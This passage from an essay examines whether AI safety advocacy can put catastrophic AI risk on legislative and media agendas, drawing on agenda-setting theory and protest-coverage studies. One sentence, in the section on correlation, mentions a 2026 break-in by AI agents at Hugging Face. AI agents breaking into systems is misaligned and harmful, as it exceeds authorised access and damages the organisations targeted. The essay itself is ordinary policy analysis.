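# How AI Safety Advocacy Gains Influence in Policy Arenas

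## The question and how it could be tested

AI safety advocacy is organised effort to make public authorities act on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as systems that escape their operators' control or that attackers use to do large-scale harm. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that by December 2026 several AI bills were circulating in the US Congress, with no agreement on which ideas should become law. It is unclear how much advocates contributed to this situation. They may have drawn the attention of legislators who would otherwise have ignored the subject, or they may have gained a hearing because Congress had turned to AI for other reasons. The same doubt applies to their dealings with governments and the news media.

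### What the advocates ask for

A letter to the leaders of the US Senate, dated 16 September 2026, gives a fair picture of the moderate programme. Twenty organisations signed it, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a policy group that works on AI legislation. They wanted the government, rather than companies, to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, and they wanted independent evaluation of the most advanced models to be compulsory. They also wanted any federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, so they opposed broad preemption, meaning a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject.

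Other groups go much further. PauseAI, a network of local organisations that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants to temporarily halt training of the most powerful general systems, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. A newer group, Irreplaceable, launched a seven-figure campaign in the week of AP's report to halt all frontier development (work on the most capable systems of the day). Its executive director argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good law.

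The field therefore contains specialist policy groups, research organisations that also take public positions, and protest networks. Consumer and civic organisations with much wider concerns join them on particular demands, as Consumer Reports and Common Cause did when they signed the September letter. Because these groups want different things, they may judge the same result differently. A law requiring independent audits would give some of them most of what they want, while a group that wants to halt development might see it as a minor concession.

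Inside advocacy seeks influence through meetings, briefings, drafting and staffing, while outside advocacy uses open letters, protests, media work and messages from constituents. Many organisations do both. Outside advocacy is easier to document because anyone can count protests and date open letters. For private meetings, researchers often have little evidence beyond the accounts of the advocates themselves, who have an incentive to impress donors.

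### Arenas, attention and salience

A policy arena is a body or public forum with its own limited agenda, which is the set of issues it is dealing with at a given time. The arenas of interest here are legislatures, executive governments and the news media. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), who developed the idea of public arenas, treated attention as a scarce resource and each arena as having a finite "carrying capacity". A committee has a limited number of hearing days and a front page has limited room, so campaigners for one issue compete with campaigners for every other.

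Attention is the share of an arena's agenda that an issue takes up. In *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect*, Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues measured it as each issue's monthly share of parliamentary questions and of newspaper stories in six West European countries. Hearings or laws can be used in the same way. A share is more informative here than a raw count. If members of a parliament ask twice as many questions about AI in a month when they ask twice as many questions overall, AI's share of the agenda has not grown.

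Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. It is distinct from what they think should be done. Pollsters commonly measure it by asking respondents to name the most important problem facing the country. Gupta (2015) gives the example of someone who believes that global warming is harmful and caused by humans, yet spends little time thinking about it. Opinion on AI looked similar in the autumn of 2026. David Shor, a pollster cited in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, roughly level with crime, even after its salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. A legislator who looked only at the 64% could badly overestimate how many votes depend on the issue.

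### Four outcomes

Campaigners and their critics often mean different things by "influence". At least four outcomes need separate evidence.

Coverage means news outlets report on the issue or the campaign. Official attention means public authorities spend time on it in questions, hearings or meetings. A formal proposal is a bill, a draft regulation or an equivalent text that an arena could adopt. A binding decision creates an enforceable obligation.

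The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how far apart the last two can be. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had safety rules in place. This is about as ambitious as formal proposals get, but both versions went to committee and neither had become law when the newspaper described them. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 of 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, and that supporters need 67 senators and 290 members of the House to override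 a presidential veto.

Some outcomes fall between these categories. In September 2026 the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord on AI with President Trump. It received a lot of coverage and took up officials' time, but AP describes it as voluntary, so it does not count as a binding decision.

### The prior-attention claim

According to the prior-attention claim, a campaign influences an arena only if the arena already attends to the issue. If the claim is right, advocates can speed up or steer an arena's work on an issue but cannot start it.

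The prior-attention claim is easily confused with the weaker and much less controversial idea that legislators must pay attention to a subject before they change policy on it. Vliegenthart and colleagues call attention by political actors a necessary condition for policy change, and Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020), in *The public, the protester, and the bill*, treat attention to the public's priorities as a precondition for acting on its preferences. But the weaker idea leaves open where the attention comes from. Suppose that advocates persuade members of a parliament that has never discussed AI to ask twenty questions about it in a year, and that a law follows. Attention would still have come before policy, as the weaker idea requires, but the prior-attention claim would be false.

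The phrase "already attends" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the level of attention, its trend, or the existence of a committee or office responsible for the issue. These often diverge. An issue that rises from 0.1% to 0.2% of the agenda is getting more attention, but still very little. A committee may be responsible for a subject but have held no hearing on it for years, in which case the subject gets almost no attention, although campaigners know whom to contact.

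A study that uses one meaning can mislead readers who have another in mind. Wouters and Lefevere (2023), in *Making their mark?*, distinguish protests that "surf" media attention that was already rising the week before from protests that "spark" attention without such a rise. This distinction is based on the trend in attention, so a protest on an issue with heavy but steady coverage could count as a spark. It would then be evidence against the trend version of the claim but not against the level version.

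Congress in late 2026 illustrates the problem in AI policy. Bills and discussion drafts were multiplying, which suggests a rising trend in attention. But AP reported that lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. The two superintelligence bills went to committees with broad remits, one for government oversight and the other for commerce, science and transportation. Whether Congress "already attended" to catastrophic AI risk depends on whether those committees count, and on whether hearings about chips or children's safety count as attention to that risk. A researcher needs to settle both points before looking at the results.

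### A simple model

A short equation makes the competing claims precise:

A(t+1) = a + rA(t) + bC(t) + g[C(t) × A(t)]

Here A(t) is the attention that an arena gives an issue in period t, say as a percentage of its agenda in a given month, and C(t) is the amount of campaign activity in that period. The constant a is the attention that arises in any case, for example from routine business, and the coefficient r measures how much attention carries over from one period to the next. The coefficient b is the effect of one unit of campaigning when prior attention is zero, and g is the amount by which that effect grows with each unit of prior attention. The campaign therefore adds C(t) × [b + gA(t)] to attention in the next period.

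In the level version of the prior-attention claim, b is zero and g is above zero. Under amplification, both are above zero, so the campaign has some effect without prior attention and a larger one where attention already exists. Under an independent effect, b is above zero and g is zero, so prior attention does not change the campaign's effect. The table gives one example of each, with campaign activity C fixed at 2.

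| Claim | b | g | Attention added when A = 0 | Attention added when A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity (prior-attention claim) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Amplification | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Independent effect | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the necessity row, the campaign adds nothing at A = 0 (0.1 × 2 × 0) and 2 units at A = 10 (0.1 × 2 × 10). The independent effect is also 2 units at A = 10, so someone who studied only campaigns on prominent issues could not tell the two claims apart. The informative cases are campaigns that began when hardly anyone in the arena was interested. These are hard to find because a failed campaign on an obscure issue leaves few traces.

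The model also shows why comparing attention before and after a campaign can mislead. If a is set to zero in the necessity row and 70% of attention carries over each month (r = 0.7), attention would fall from 10 to 7 without the campaign and from 10 to 9 with it. An observer would see a decline and might conclude that the campaign had failed, although it had added 2 units. Measuring the campaign's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which nobody observes directly.

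Clark, Gilligan and Golder (2006) argue in *A simple multivariate test for asymmetric hypotheses* that standard regression models with a multiplied term, like C × A here, can test claims of necessity in terms of probabilities. They consider deterministic tests, in which a single counterexample refutes an "only if" claim, inappropriate in the social world. The trend version of the claim can be tested by replacing the level of attention in the multiplied term with the recent change in attention. The version about responsibility instead uses a variable that equals 1 if a responsible committee or office exists and 0 if it does not. In either case, the new variable also needs its own term so that its separate effect does not end up in g.

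Bernardi and colleagues' amplification hypothesis is that protest strengthens the effect of the public's priorities on the share of legislation devoted to an issue. This interaction is related to the prior-attention claim, but it involves the public's existing concern rather than the legislature's. Voters may consider an issue important while legislators neglect it, so support for the hypothesis would not by itself establish the prior-attention claim.

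An estimate of b will never be exactly zero, and an imprecise estimate near zero is compatible both with necessity and with a useful independent effect. The equation's linear form also breaks down at high levels of attention. If r + gC stays at 1 or above, predicted attention can grow without limit, which is impossible for a share of a finite agenda.

### Why a correlation settles little

If AI safety campaigns and congressional attention to AI rise together, the campaigns may have caused the attention, or the attention may have drawn the campaigns. Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington*, accept that interest groups can put new policy ideas into circulation, but hold that in most cases a lobbying community stays very small unless officials act on those ideas. Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues (2009), in *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the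 Demand for Lobbying*, found that congressional hearings, along with social mobilisation and economic trends, help determine how many lobbyists are active in an issue area. One would therefore expect the number of AI groups in Washington to grow whether they were causing the attention or responding to it.

Protest raises the same difficulty. *Protest Events* (Soule, McAdam and colleagues, 1999) studied the US women's movement between 1956 and 1979 and asked whether protest was a cause or a consequence of congressional hearings and votes. Vliegenthart and colleagues, who cite that study as evidence that protest was a consequence, tested both directions in European data. They used a test of Granger causality, in which campaign activity "Granger-causes" attention if past campaign activity improves a prediction of attention that already uses past attention. The reverse test showed that parliamentary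 questions also predicted later media-covered protest, by way of newspaper coverage, so influence can evidently flow in both directions.

Putting the supposed cause in an earlier month than the effect helps, but it may miss influence that works within a few weeks. It also doesn't account for outside events that drive both campaigning and attention, such as the summer 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories of the September letter to the Senate cited that summer's incidents, along with whistleblower accounts, as grounds for action. Members of Congress were reacting too. In an interview quoted by thezvi, the advocate Nate Soares said that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention, and recalled about six members dropping in on a single meeting. If campaigners respond to an incident within weeks and a committee takes months to schedule a hearing,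 the hearing will look like an effect of the campaign in a model with time lags, even if the incident would have produced it anyway.

Better tests need campaign activity that varies for reasons unrelated to attention to the issue. Researchers could compare legislatures that faced the same incident but very different amounts of campaigning, or advocates could choose at random which offices to brief first. Few AI campaigns allow such clear comparisons. Much of the available evidence consists of records of who met whom before a bill appeared and whose wording ended up in it. Researchers can use these records to establish that advocates wrote a clause, but it is much harder to tell from them whether legislators would have acted on the issue without the advocates.

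## How issues get onto government agendas

According to the prior-attention claim, campaigners depend on attention that already exists. Its plausibility depends partly on where attention comes from, which political scientists have studied since the early 1970s. Most of their theories start from the premise that attention is scarce, but they differ over what outsiders can achieve in an arena where there is no interest in their issue.

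### Scarce attention

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) point out in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* that a government cannot respond to each problem in proportion to its severity, because its agenda is finite. Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas (2014), in *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It*, cite research finding that women's rights nearly disappeared from European agendas during economic hardship. Campaigners can lose ground in this way even if they have done nothing wrong.

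Issues that already have a place on an agenda tend to keep it. *Specifying the media's political agenda-setting power* (Walgrave and Nuytemans, 2004) tracked 110 issues week by week in Belgium from 1993 to 2000. The best predictor of what members of parliament asked ministers about was what they had asked about in earlier weeks. A rise of one standard deviation in parliament's attention to an issue in any one of the previous four weeks was associated with a rise of 0.09 to 0.18 standard deviations in its current attention. The corresponding figures were only 0.03 for television news from the week before and 0.04 for newspaper coverage from four weeks before. Some of this persistence may reflect problems that remained unsolved.

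Researchers also want to know how crowded an agenda is. According to Lewallen (2026), in *Big & rich*, the most common measure of how widely attention is spread is Shannon's H, which comes from information theory:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is an issue's share of the agenda, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all issues. H is zero if one issue takes up the whole agenda. It reaches its maximum, ln N, when N issues have equal shares.

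Suppose an agenda has 25 issues, each with 4% of the attention. Then H is ln 25, or about 3.22. Now suppose a crisis gives one issue half the attention and leaves the other 24 with about 2.1% each. The large issue contributes 0.347 to the sum and the small ones together contribute 1.936, so H falls to about 2.28, roughly the same as for an agenda of ten equal issues. Each of the 24 smaller issues has lost nearly half its attention, although nothing about these issues has changed.

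Walgrave and Nuytemans's shares of attention for 30 broad issues in Belgium give an H of about 3.1 for parliament and 2.9 for Flemish television news, out of a maximum of 3.4, so parliament's attention was somewhat more spread out. Boydstun and colleagues note that an issue has a better chance of getting some attention on a diverse agenda, while the few issues on a narrow agenda each get much more. However, H does not show which issues get the most attention, and it would stay the same if AI and agriculture swapped shares.

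### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the multiple streams framework in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), he built directly on the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations. In that model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decisions often exist independently and combine unpredictably. An organisation may adopt a solution because it was available when a decision was due, without searching for the best answer to a problem.

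Kingdon distinguished three streams of activity. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. Policymakers learn about them from indicators such as accident statistics, from feedback on existing programmes and from focusing events, which are sudden, visible and usually harmful. The policy stream contains the ideas and proposals that specialists inside and outside government develop. The political stream consists of the national mood, elections, changes of government and pressure from organised groups.

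A policy window is a short period in which the streams can be joined. A new problem or a political change usually opens it. Somebody then has to persuade decision-makers that a particular proposal addresses the problem. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe them as people who invest considerable time, energy and resources in changing the agenda.

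A hypothetical example is a law requiring independent evaluation of AI models. Specialists might draft it years before any legislator is interested. A serious accident might later convince officials that unevaluated models are dangerous, and an election might bring in a majority willing to regulate. Even then, supporters of liability rules or export controls could cite the accident in support of their own proposals. The policy entrepreneur would therefore have to bring the responsible committee a usable draft and a convincing argument that evaluation would have prevented the accident.

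Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that people may need to produce solutions before an issue gets attention, because policymakers often turn to another problem before they have time to consider options from scratch. They add that most windows of opportunity close without major policy change. An organisation that starts drafting proposals after an accident will probably be too late.

The main objection is that researchers tend to identify policy windows only in hindsight. If a law passed, they can always conclude that a window was open. If a similar bill failed, they can say that the window was closed or the streams were not ready, so no outcome could count against the theory.

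Loose terminology makes this worse. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 whose abstracts described applying or testing it. They also quote an earlier review's complaint that researchers used the same vocabulary without sharing definitions. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) object that it is unclear who acts in each stream and how they interact. This is a difficulty for AI advocacy, where one organisation may publicise an incident, draft a bill and lobby for it.

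In *From policy theory to application*, Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis offer a testable hypothesis that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. For a fair test, researchers would have to define windows in advance, for instance as the six months after a change of government or after an accident above a certain severity. They could then count how many windows passed without a change in the agenda, and check whether having an entrepreneur made a difference.

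### Long stability and sudden change

Kingdon's framework concerns the moment when an issue moves. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, published in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), also covers the long periods without movement. In their theory, legislators cannot follow every subject closely, so they leave most of them to small communities of specialists, such as one committee, one agency and the industry they oversee. Members of a community share an understanding of what the issue is about, called a policy image, and usually absorb criticism with small adjustments. This is negative feedback, because the response to a disturbance restores the existing policy.

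Positive feedback, by contrast, makes each change more likely to lead to another. A critical news story may prompt a hearing, which draws in new groups, whose complaints lead to more stories. Other politicians then see something to gain from the issue. The specialists lose control, and policy can change a great deal before it stabilizes again.

American nuclear power is the standard example. Boydstun and colleagues write that discussion in the 1950s centred on scientific progress and "atoms for peace". In the late 1960s it widened to environmental damage, health risks and the spread of weapons. The new frames were more critical. There were also more of them, which gave people with different concerns a reason to take part.

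A second route to change is to take the issue to a different venue, meaning another institution with the authority to decide it. Opponents of nuclear power took their case beyond the specialised agency and congressional committee that had promoted the technology, to courts, licensing hearings and other committees. Image and venue affect each other. People leave decisions about a technology to scientists and engineers when they see it as a scientific achievement, but once they see it as a health hazard, other authorities can claim a role. Venue also helps explain why preemption matters so much to AI safety advocates, since a broad federal rule overriding state law would close the state legislatures to them.

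### The pattern of tiny and very large changes

According to Baumgartner and Jones's theory, governments have limited attention, so they ignore most changes in the world and occasionally overreact to a few. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) call this disproportionate information processing in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*. If governments instead adjusted policy in proportion to changes in the world, the sizes of the adjustments across all policies should roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, because thousands of largely independent problems would be getting better or worse and their ups and downs would partly cancel out.

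Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy change to an earthquake. Friction holds two tectonic plates in place while pressure builds, and then they slip suddenly. The size of the slip depends on the accumulated pressure rather than on whatever happened just before. In government, the friction comes from limited attention and from rules that make decisions harder, such as requirements that several bodies agree.

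Researchers measure the pattern with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives large deviations heavy weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose that 98 of 100 budget items stay the same, one grows by 50% and one shrinks by 50%. The variance is 50 and the average fourth power is 125,000, so kurtosis is 125,000/2,500, or 50.

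Baumgartner and colleagues measured the kurtosis of changes in government activity over several decades in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Every distribution had significantly higher kurtosis than a normal distribution, a pattern of long stability interrupted by large jumps. Within each country, kurtosis rose from the information that reaches government, to parliamentary activity, to outputs such as budgets. The pattern was therefore stronger where decisions were harder to make. An advocate is therefore likely to find a parliamentary question easier to get than a law, even if both concern the same incident.

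*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found that budget changes in many Western democracies follow a power function, meaning that doubling the size of a change always divides its frequency by the same factor. If that factor were four, changes of 40% would be a quarter as common as changes of 20%, and changes of 80% would be a quarter as common as changes of 40%. In a normal distribution, large changes become rare much faster. The distribution had the same general form in parliamentary and presidential systems, although its parameters varied with their institutions.

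Researchers have questioned these measurements. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, caution against inferring power laws from the usual logarithmic plots. Workman and Thomas (2024) report a debate over whether L-kurtosis, a variant of kurtosis that works better with small samples, captures the features of the data that the theory is about.

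The main objection is that very uneven policy outputs need not come from friction in government. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* presents evidence that the variance of inputs such as public opinion itself changes over time, which could also make outputs uneven. Baumgartner and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that institutions within one country face the same inputs, so differences between them must have another cause. But advocates still cannot use a distribution across all issues to tell when policy on their own issue will change, or whether their campaign would contribute.

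### The Urgenda case

Dutch climate campaigners changed venue in 2013 by turning to the courts. The environmental foundation Urgenda and about 900 citizens sued the state, arguing that it had committed itself to preventing dangerous climate change and was violating its duty to protect its citizens by doing too little. In June 2015 a district court ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by 2020. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019.

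The choice of a court matters for the prior-attention claim because judges do not need to have shown any earlier interest in the subject. A parliament can ignore a petition indefinitely, but a court must respond to a properly filed case, even if only to dismiss it.

*Agenda-Setting Effects of Climate Change Litigation* (Wonneberger and Vliegenthart, 2021) examines how Urgenda's lawsuit against the government affected the press and parliament. It treats the lawsuit as a focusing event, partly because Urgenda staged it as one, with a well-known climate scientist at the first announcement. The study found 487 articles about the case in four national newspapers and 25 parliamentary questions between January 2012 and January 2020. Coverage first peaked in November 2012, when Urgenda wrote to the government. Members of parliament asked their first questions about the lawsuit only after Urgenda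 had won a binding ruling in 2015 and the government had announced that it would appeal.

In their statistical model, which controlled for key events in the case, newspaper coverage predicted later parliamentary questions, but questions did not predict later coverage. One additional article led to 0.12 additional questions after eight months. This figure covers an isolated extra article and everything that followed from it, so multiplying it by the total number of articles is wrong and would give 58 questions, more than twice the actual number.

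Each additional article about the lawsuit also led to about seven more on climate policy and five more on climate change in general, though these estimates are very uncertain. There was weaker, only marginally significant evidence that coverage of the lawsuit increased parliamentary questions about climate policy as a whole. Parliament also influenced the press, since each additional question on climate policy predicted about eight more newspaper articles on that subject.

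The study supports the idea that taking a dispute to a new venue can bring it into other arenas. It is much less informative about subjects that nobody in parliament cares about, because members asked 1,151 questions about climate policy, emissions and energy over the same eight years, so the lawsuit did not introduce the subject to them. Urgenda also won, so the study is not evidence of what a defeat would have done. Asking a question takes politicians little effort, and Wonneberger and Vliegenthart did not test whether coverage changed legislation.

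### Events, organised groups and fading interest

Accidents and disasters can put an issue on the agenda overnight, whereas lawsuits take years to prepare. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines when such events have this effect. It defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrated in a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time, which leaves officials and industry little opportunity to manage the news.

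These features alone are not enough. Birkland placed great weight on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. After American earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers could explain to Congress what had gone wrong and what research and building standards were needed. Hurricanes did as much damage or more, but no similar community existed, and Congress mainly discussed relief for the victims. Groups that benefit from existing policy try to limit an event's influence on policy by presenting it as an isolated failure.

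Research on climate change also suggests that damage alone draws limited attention. Wonneberger and Vliegenthart cite studies from several countries in which climate summits and activists' efforts drove media attention more than extreme weather did.

The concept of a focusing event can lead to the same circular reasoning as that of a policy window. If researchers call an accident a focusing event only after it has attracted attention, they cannot learn why other accidents did not. Birkland's term "potential focusing event" avoids this problem if researchers also collect the accidents that people soon forgot. The concept still doesn't cover harms that build up gradually and never produce a suitable event.

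Public attention to an issue may not last. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. In the pre-problem stage, conditions may already be bad, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. An event then alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. Their interest gradually declines as they become discouraged or bored. In the post-problem stage, the issue receives only occasional attention, though usually more than before the cycle began. The agencies and programmes created when attention was highest often survive.

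Downs expected public attention to rise and then fade for problems that most people do not suffer from directly, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting in themselves. He said little about how long each stage of this cycle lasts, and not every issue follows it. In the Dutch newspapers that Wonneberger and Vliegenthart studied, peaks in climate coverage became higher over eight years. Walgrave and Nuytemans also found Belgian news agendas surprisingly stable. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between one month's news agenda and the next averaged between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with 0.63 for parliament and 0.55 for government. These figures describe whole agendas, so individual issues may still have risen and fallen quickly.

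### Where the predictions differ

The theories all imply that campaigning works better when attention is rising. They differ more on campaigns that start too early or continue after attention peaks.

| Theory | While the arena shows no interest | While attention is rising | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Little visible effect, but specialists can prepare proposals | Large effect if a proposal is ready and politics are favourable | Little effect until another window opens |
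| Punctuated equilibrium | Resistance in the usual venue, but another venue may respond | Each gain makes the next easier | A new policy image and new venues protect the change |
| Birkland's focusing events | Little effect, but groups can organise | Large effect after an event if a group is ready | Effect depends on whether opponents contain the issue |
| Issue-attention cycle | Little public response | Strong demand for quick solutions | Declining interest, but new agencies remain |

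The multiple streams framework comes closest to the prior-attention claim. In the equation from the previous section, b would be near zero and g above zero, so campaigning would add attention only where some already existed. But that equation includes only campaigning in the current period. A proposal written three years earlier, when nobody was interested, might determine what happens once a policy window opens. A researcher who looked only for an immediate rise in attention would wrongly conclude that the earlier work had no effect.

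Birkland's theory makes a similar prediction about campaigns without an event. But in his theory, official attention can start from almost nothing, because an event raises it within days. The level version of the claim, which requires substantial attention beforehand, could then fail while the trend version, which requires only a recent rise, holds. Downs's cycle also fits the trend version, although later campaigners can approach the agencies that remain after the peak even when few people are interested.

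Punctuated equilibrium is the hardest theory to reconcile with the claim. Heavy attention from a settled community of specialists may make an issue harder to move, and g would then be negative for as long as their policy image held. Meanwhile, a campaign could start from nothing in another venue. The claim might therefore be false of the political system as a whole even if it is true of one committee, and researchers who study only that committee would miss the difference.

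Research on news coverage contains the same disagreement. Walgrave and Nuytemans list two competing hypotheses. One is that coverage has more influence when an issue is already on the political agenda, especially if politicians have solutions at hand. The other is that coverage has more influence on new issues, because politicians have not yet taken a position and are still looking for information. Their own analysis pools all issues, so it cannot show which is right. Both could be true if politicians respond most to an issue that someone is already responsible for but on which few have made up their minds. To test this, researchers would need to measure how settled politicians' views are as well as how much attention they pay.

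## When campaigns raise news coverage

Few politicians or voters see a protest in person, so campaigners depend on journalists to report it. Researchers can date news coverage more precisely than any other outcome, because newspapers and broadcasters leave a daily record. That makes coverage useful for testing the prior-attention claim.

### Protest and television news in Brussels

The most detailed test comes from Belgium. Wouters and Lefevere collected every report on a Brussels protest that aired on the main evening newscasts of the two largest Flemish broadcasters between January 2003 and June 2019. They found 1,277 reports on 931 protests, since both broadcasters covered some of the same events. They used an archive of all 242,871 items from these newscasts to track attention to each protest's issue in the four weeks before and after the protest.

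The study defined issues narrowly. After a protest by fishermen, for example, it counted news items about fish quotas but not those about subsidies for dairy farmers. It subtracted the issue's average share of news items over the previous year from its share each week. If asylum normally took up 2% of the news and rose to 8% in the week after a protest, its coverage was 6 percentage points above normal.

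Wouters and Lefevere sorted the reports into five patterns, depending on whether attention was significantly above normal in the week before the protest and in the two weeks after it.

| Pattern | Share of reports | Peak above normal | Average turnout | Linked to a focusing event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rise afterwards | 39% | none | 2,246 | 4% |
| Short rise from nothing | 25% | under 2 points | 4,058 | 4% |
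| Lasting rise from nothing | 7% | about 4 points | 3,813 | 10% |
| Short extension of an existing rise | 11% | about 4 points | 3,801 | 4% |
| Lasting extension of an existing rise | 18% | about 10 points | 7,982 | 26% |

The protests in the last row had the most impressive figures, but they were also the most likely to follow a terrorist attack, a disaster or a similar event. To separate the role of the protest from that of its circumstances, Wouters and Lefevere ran regressions that predicted attention in the week after the protest. Features of the protest, such as turnout, disruption and whether a union organised it, explained only 7% of the variance on their own. Features of the news, namely whether attention was already rising and whether the protest was linked to a focusing event, an ongoing crisis or a routine event such as a summit, explained 24%. Adding the protest features to the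 news features raised this only to 26%.

The last model lets the effect of a focusing event depend on whether attention was already rising. The relevant coefficients are −0.58 for a focusing event, 1.69 for a prior rise, and 7.11 for the combination. A protest with both therefore gets about 8.2 percentage points more attention, the sum of the three, than a protest with neither. The prior rise alone accounts for 1.69 of those points, so a focusing event adds about 6.5 points when attention was already rising.

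Without a prior rise in attention, only the −0.58 remains. Its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is 1.03, so it is indistinguishable from zero, and a protest had no measurable effect when the news had neglected the event. Ongoing crises, such as the arrival of many refugees in Europe from 2015, had a similar effect to focusing events, with a combined total of 7.7 points. Routine events made no measurable difference, whether or not attention was rising.

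### Rises that began from nothing

About a third of the reports (412 of 1,277) preceded a rise in attention that had not begun the week before. A strict version of the prior-attention claim implies that protests never cause such rises.

In the published figures, attention was already above normal before about 35% of the reports. It then rose in roughly 83% of those cases, compared with about 50% of the cases where attention had been normal. If these differences reflected the effect of protest, they would suggest that protest is more likely to raise attention when it is already high, but can also raise it from normal levels.

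However, the study has no comparison weeks without a protest. Some issues would have risen in the news anyway, and coverage that was already rising might have kept rising. Both percentages therefore overstate the effect of protest by an unknown amount. The gap between them could be entirely due to attention tending to persist from one week to the next.

Another problem is that reports on the protest itself count towards attention in the following week. The archive averages about 280 items a week across the two broadcasters, so one item is worth roughly 0.35 points. A short rise of under 2 points is then fewer than six extra items, and one or two of those may be about the protest. When Wouters and Lefevere removed every item that mentioned protest, the share of cases with no rise went up from 39% to 69%. They consider this filter too strict, because Belgian reports on protests usually discuss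 the issue as well. Still, such a large change suggests that many of the smaller rises consisted mainly of news about protests.

The timing of a rise in coverage can make a protest's effect look smaller or larger than it was. Organisers announce large protests in advance, so they may have caused a rise that began before the protest. They may also schedule a protest for the eve of an international meeting, and the rise in coverage that the meeting produces can then seem to start with the protest.

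The sample also leaves out protests that neither broadcaster reported. Wouters and Lefevere expect that including them would make protest look weaker, and they are probably right. Journalists are more likely to cover a protest when its issue is already in the news, so protests that were covered when their issue was getting little attention may have been unusually newsworthy. For an ordinary protest on an obscure issue, the chance of a rise in coverage is probably well below 50%.

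Even so, the 412 cases are unlikely to all be coincidences or artefacts. The results count against the trend version of the claim, but less clearly against the level version. Protests about work made up 40% of the short rises from nothing but 30% of the whole sample, and news programmes cover work all the time.

### What keeps coverage going

A campaign usually needs more than a week of coverage. *Street demonstrations and the media agenda*, by Jennings and Saunders, examined 48 demonstrations in nine European countries between 2009 and 2013. Researchers had chosen these demonstrations for a survey of participants, regardless of whether the press reported them, so the sample avoids the main selection problem of the Belgian study. For each one, Jennings and Saunders counted articles on its issue in four national newspapers over 17 weeks, starting 12 weeks before the demonstration.

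They tested three shapes of response: a jump confined to the week of the demonstration, a lasting step from the following week, and a steady upward or downward trend after that. The best description was a step of about 72.6 articles a week combined with a decline of 22.5 articles for each week that passed. The estimated change t weeks after the demonstration is therefore:

72.6 − 22.5t

The formula gives about 50 extra articles in the first week after the demonstration, 28 in the second and 5 in the third. It gives −17 in the fourth week, probably because it fits a straight line to a decline that levels off. On average, the extra coverage had almost disappeared within a month.

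Larger demonstrations got more coverage and kept it for longer. In the week of the event, every 5,000 or so additional participants were associated with one more article. Aggressive behaviour by demonstrators and police raised coverage of the issue in the week of the demonstration but lowered it the week after, and coverage then slowly recovered. Each one-standard-deviation increase in aggression was associated with an estimated 14 more articles in the first week and 15 fewer in the second.

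Turnout mattered less in Brussels, where it had no significant effect once Wouters and Lefevere accounted for the state of the news. The two findings can be reconciled, partly because the demonstrations differed in size. The average demonstration had around 39,000 participants in the nine-country study and 4,000 in Brussels. Wouters and Lefevere also found that larger and more disruptive protests got longer reports, and that the longer reports explained these protests' effect on later attention. Size may therefore help mainly by making the first report more prominent.

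Jennings and Saunders found that coverage faded faster when a particular event had prompted the demonstration. Their category of events includes planned occasions such as climate summits, which reporters attend whether or not anyone demonstrates and leave when the summit ends. Such occasions belong with the routine events that made no difference in Brussels, so the finding need not contradict the large effect of focusing events in Belgium.

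Neither study can fully separate the effect of a demonstration from the effects of other events that month. Jennings and Saunders give the example of a May Day march in Barcelona in 2010, after which weekly coverage of social justice rose from 99 articles to 178 four weeks later. They attribute the rise partly to the march's size and lack of violence. But the Spanish government announced severe spending cuts on 12 May, which would have produced many such articles even without a march.

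### Tactics and tone
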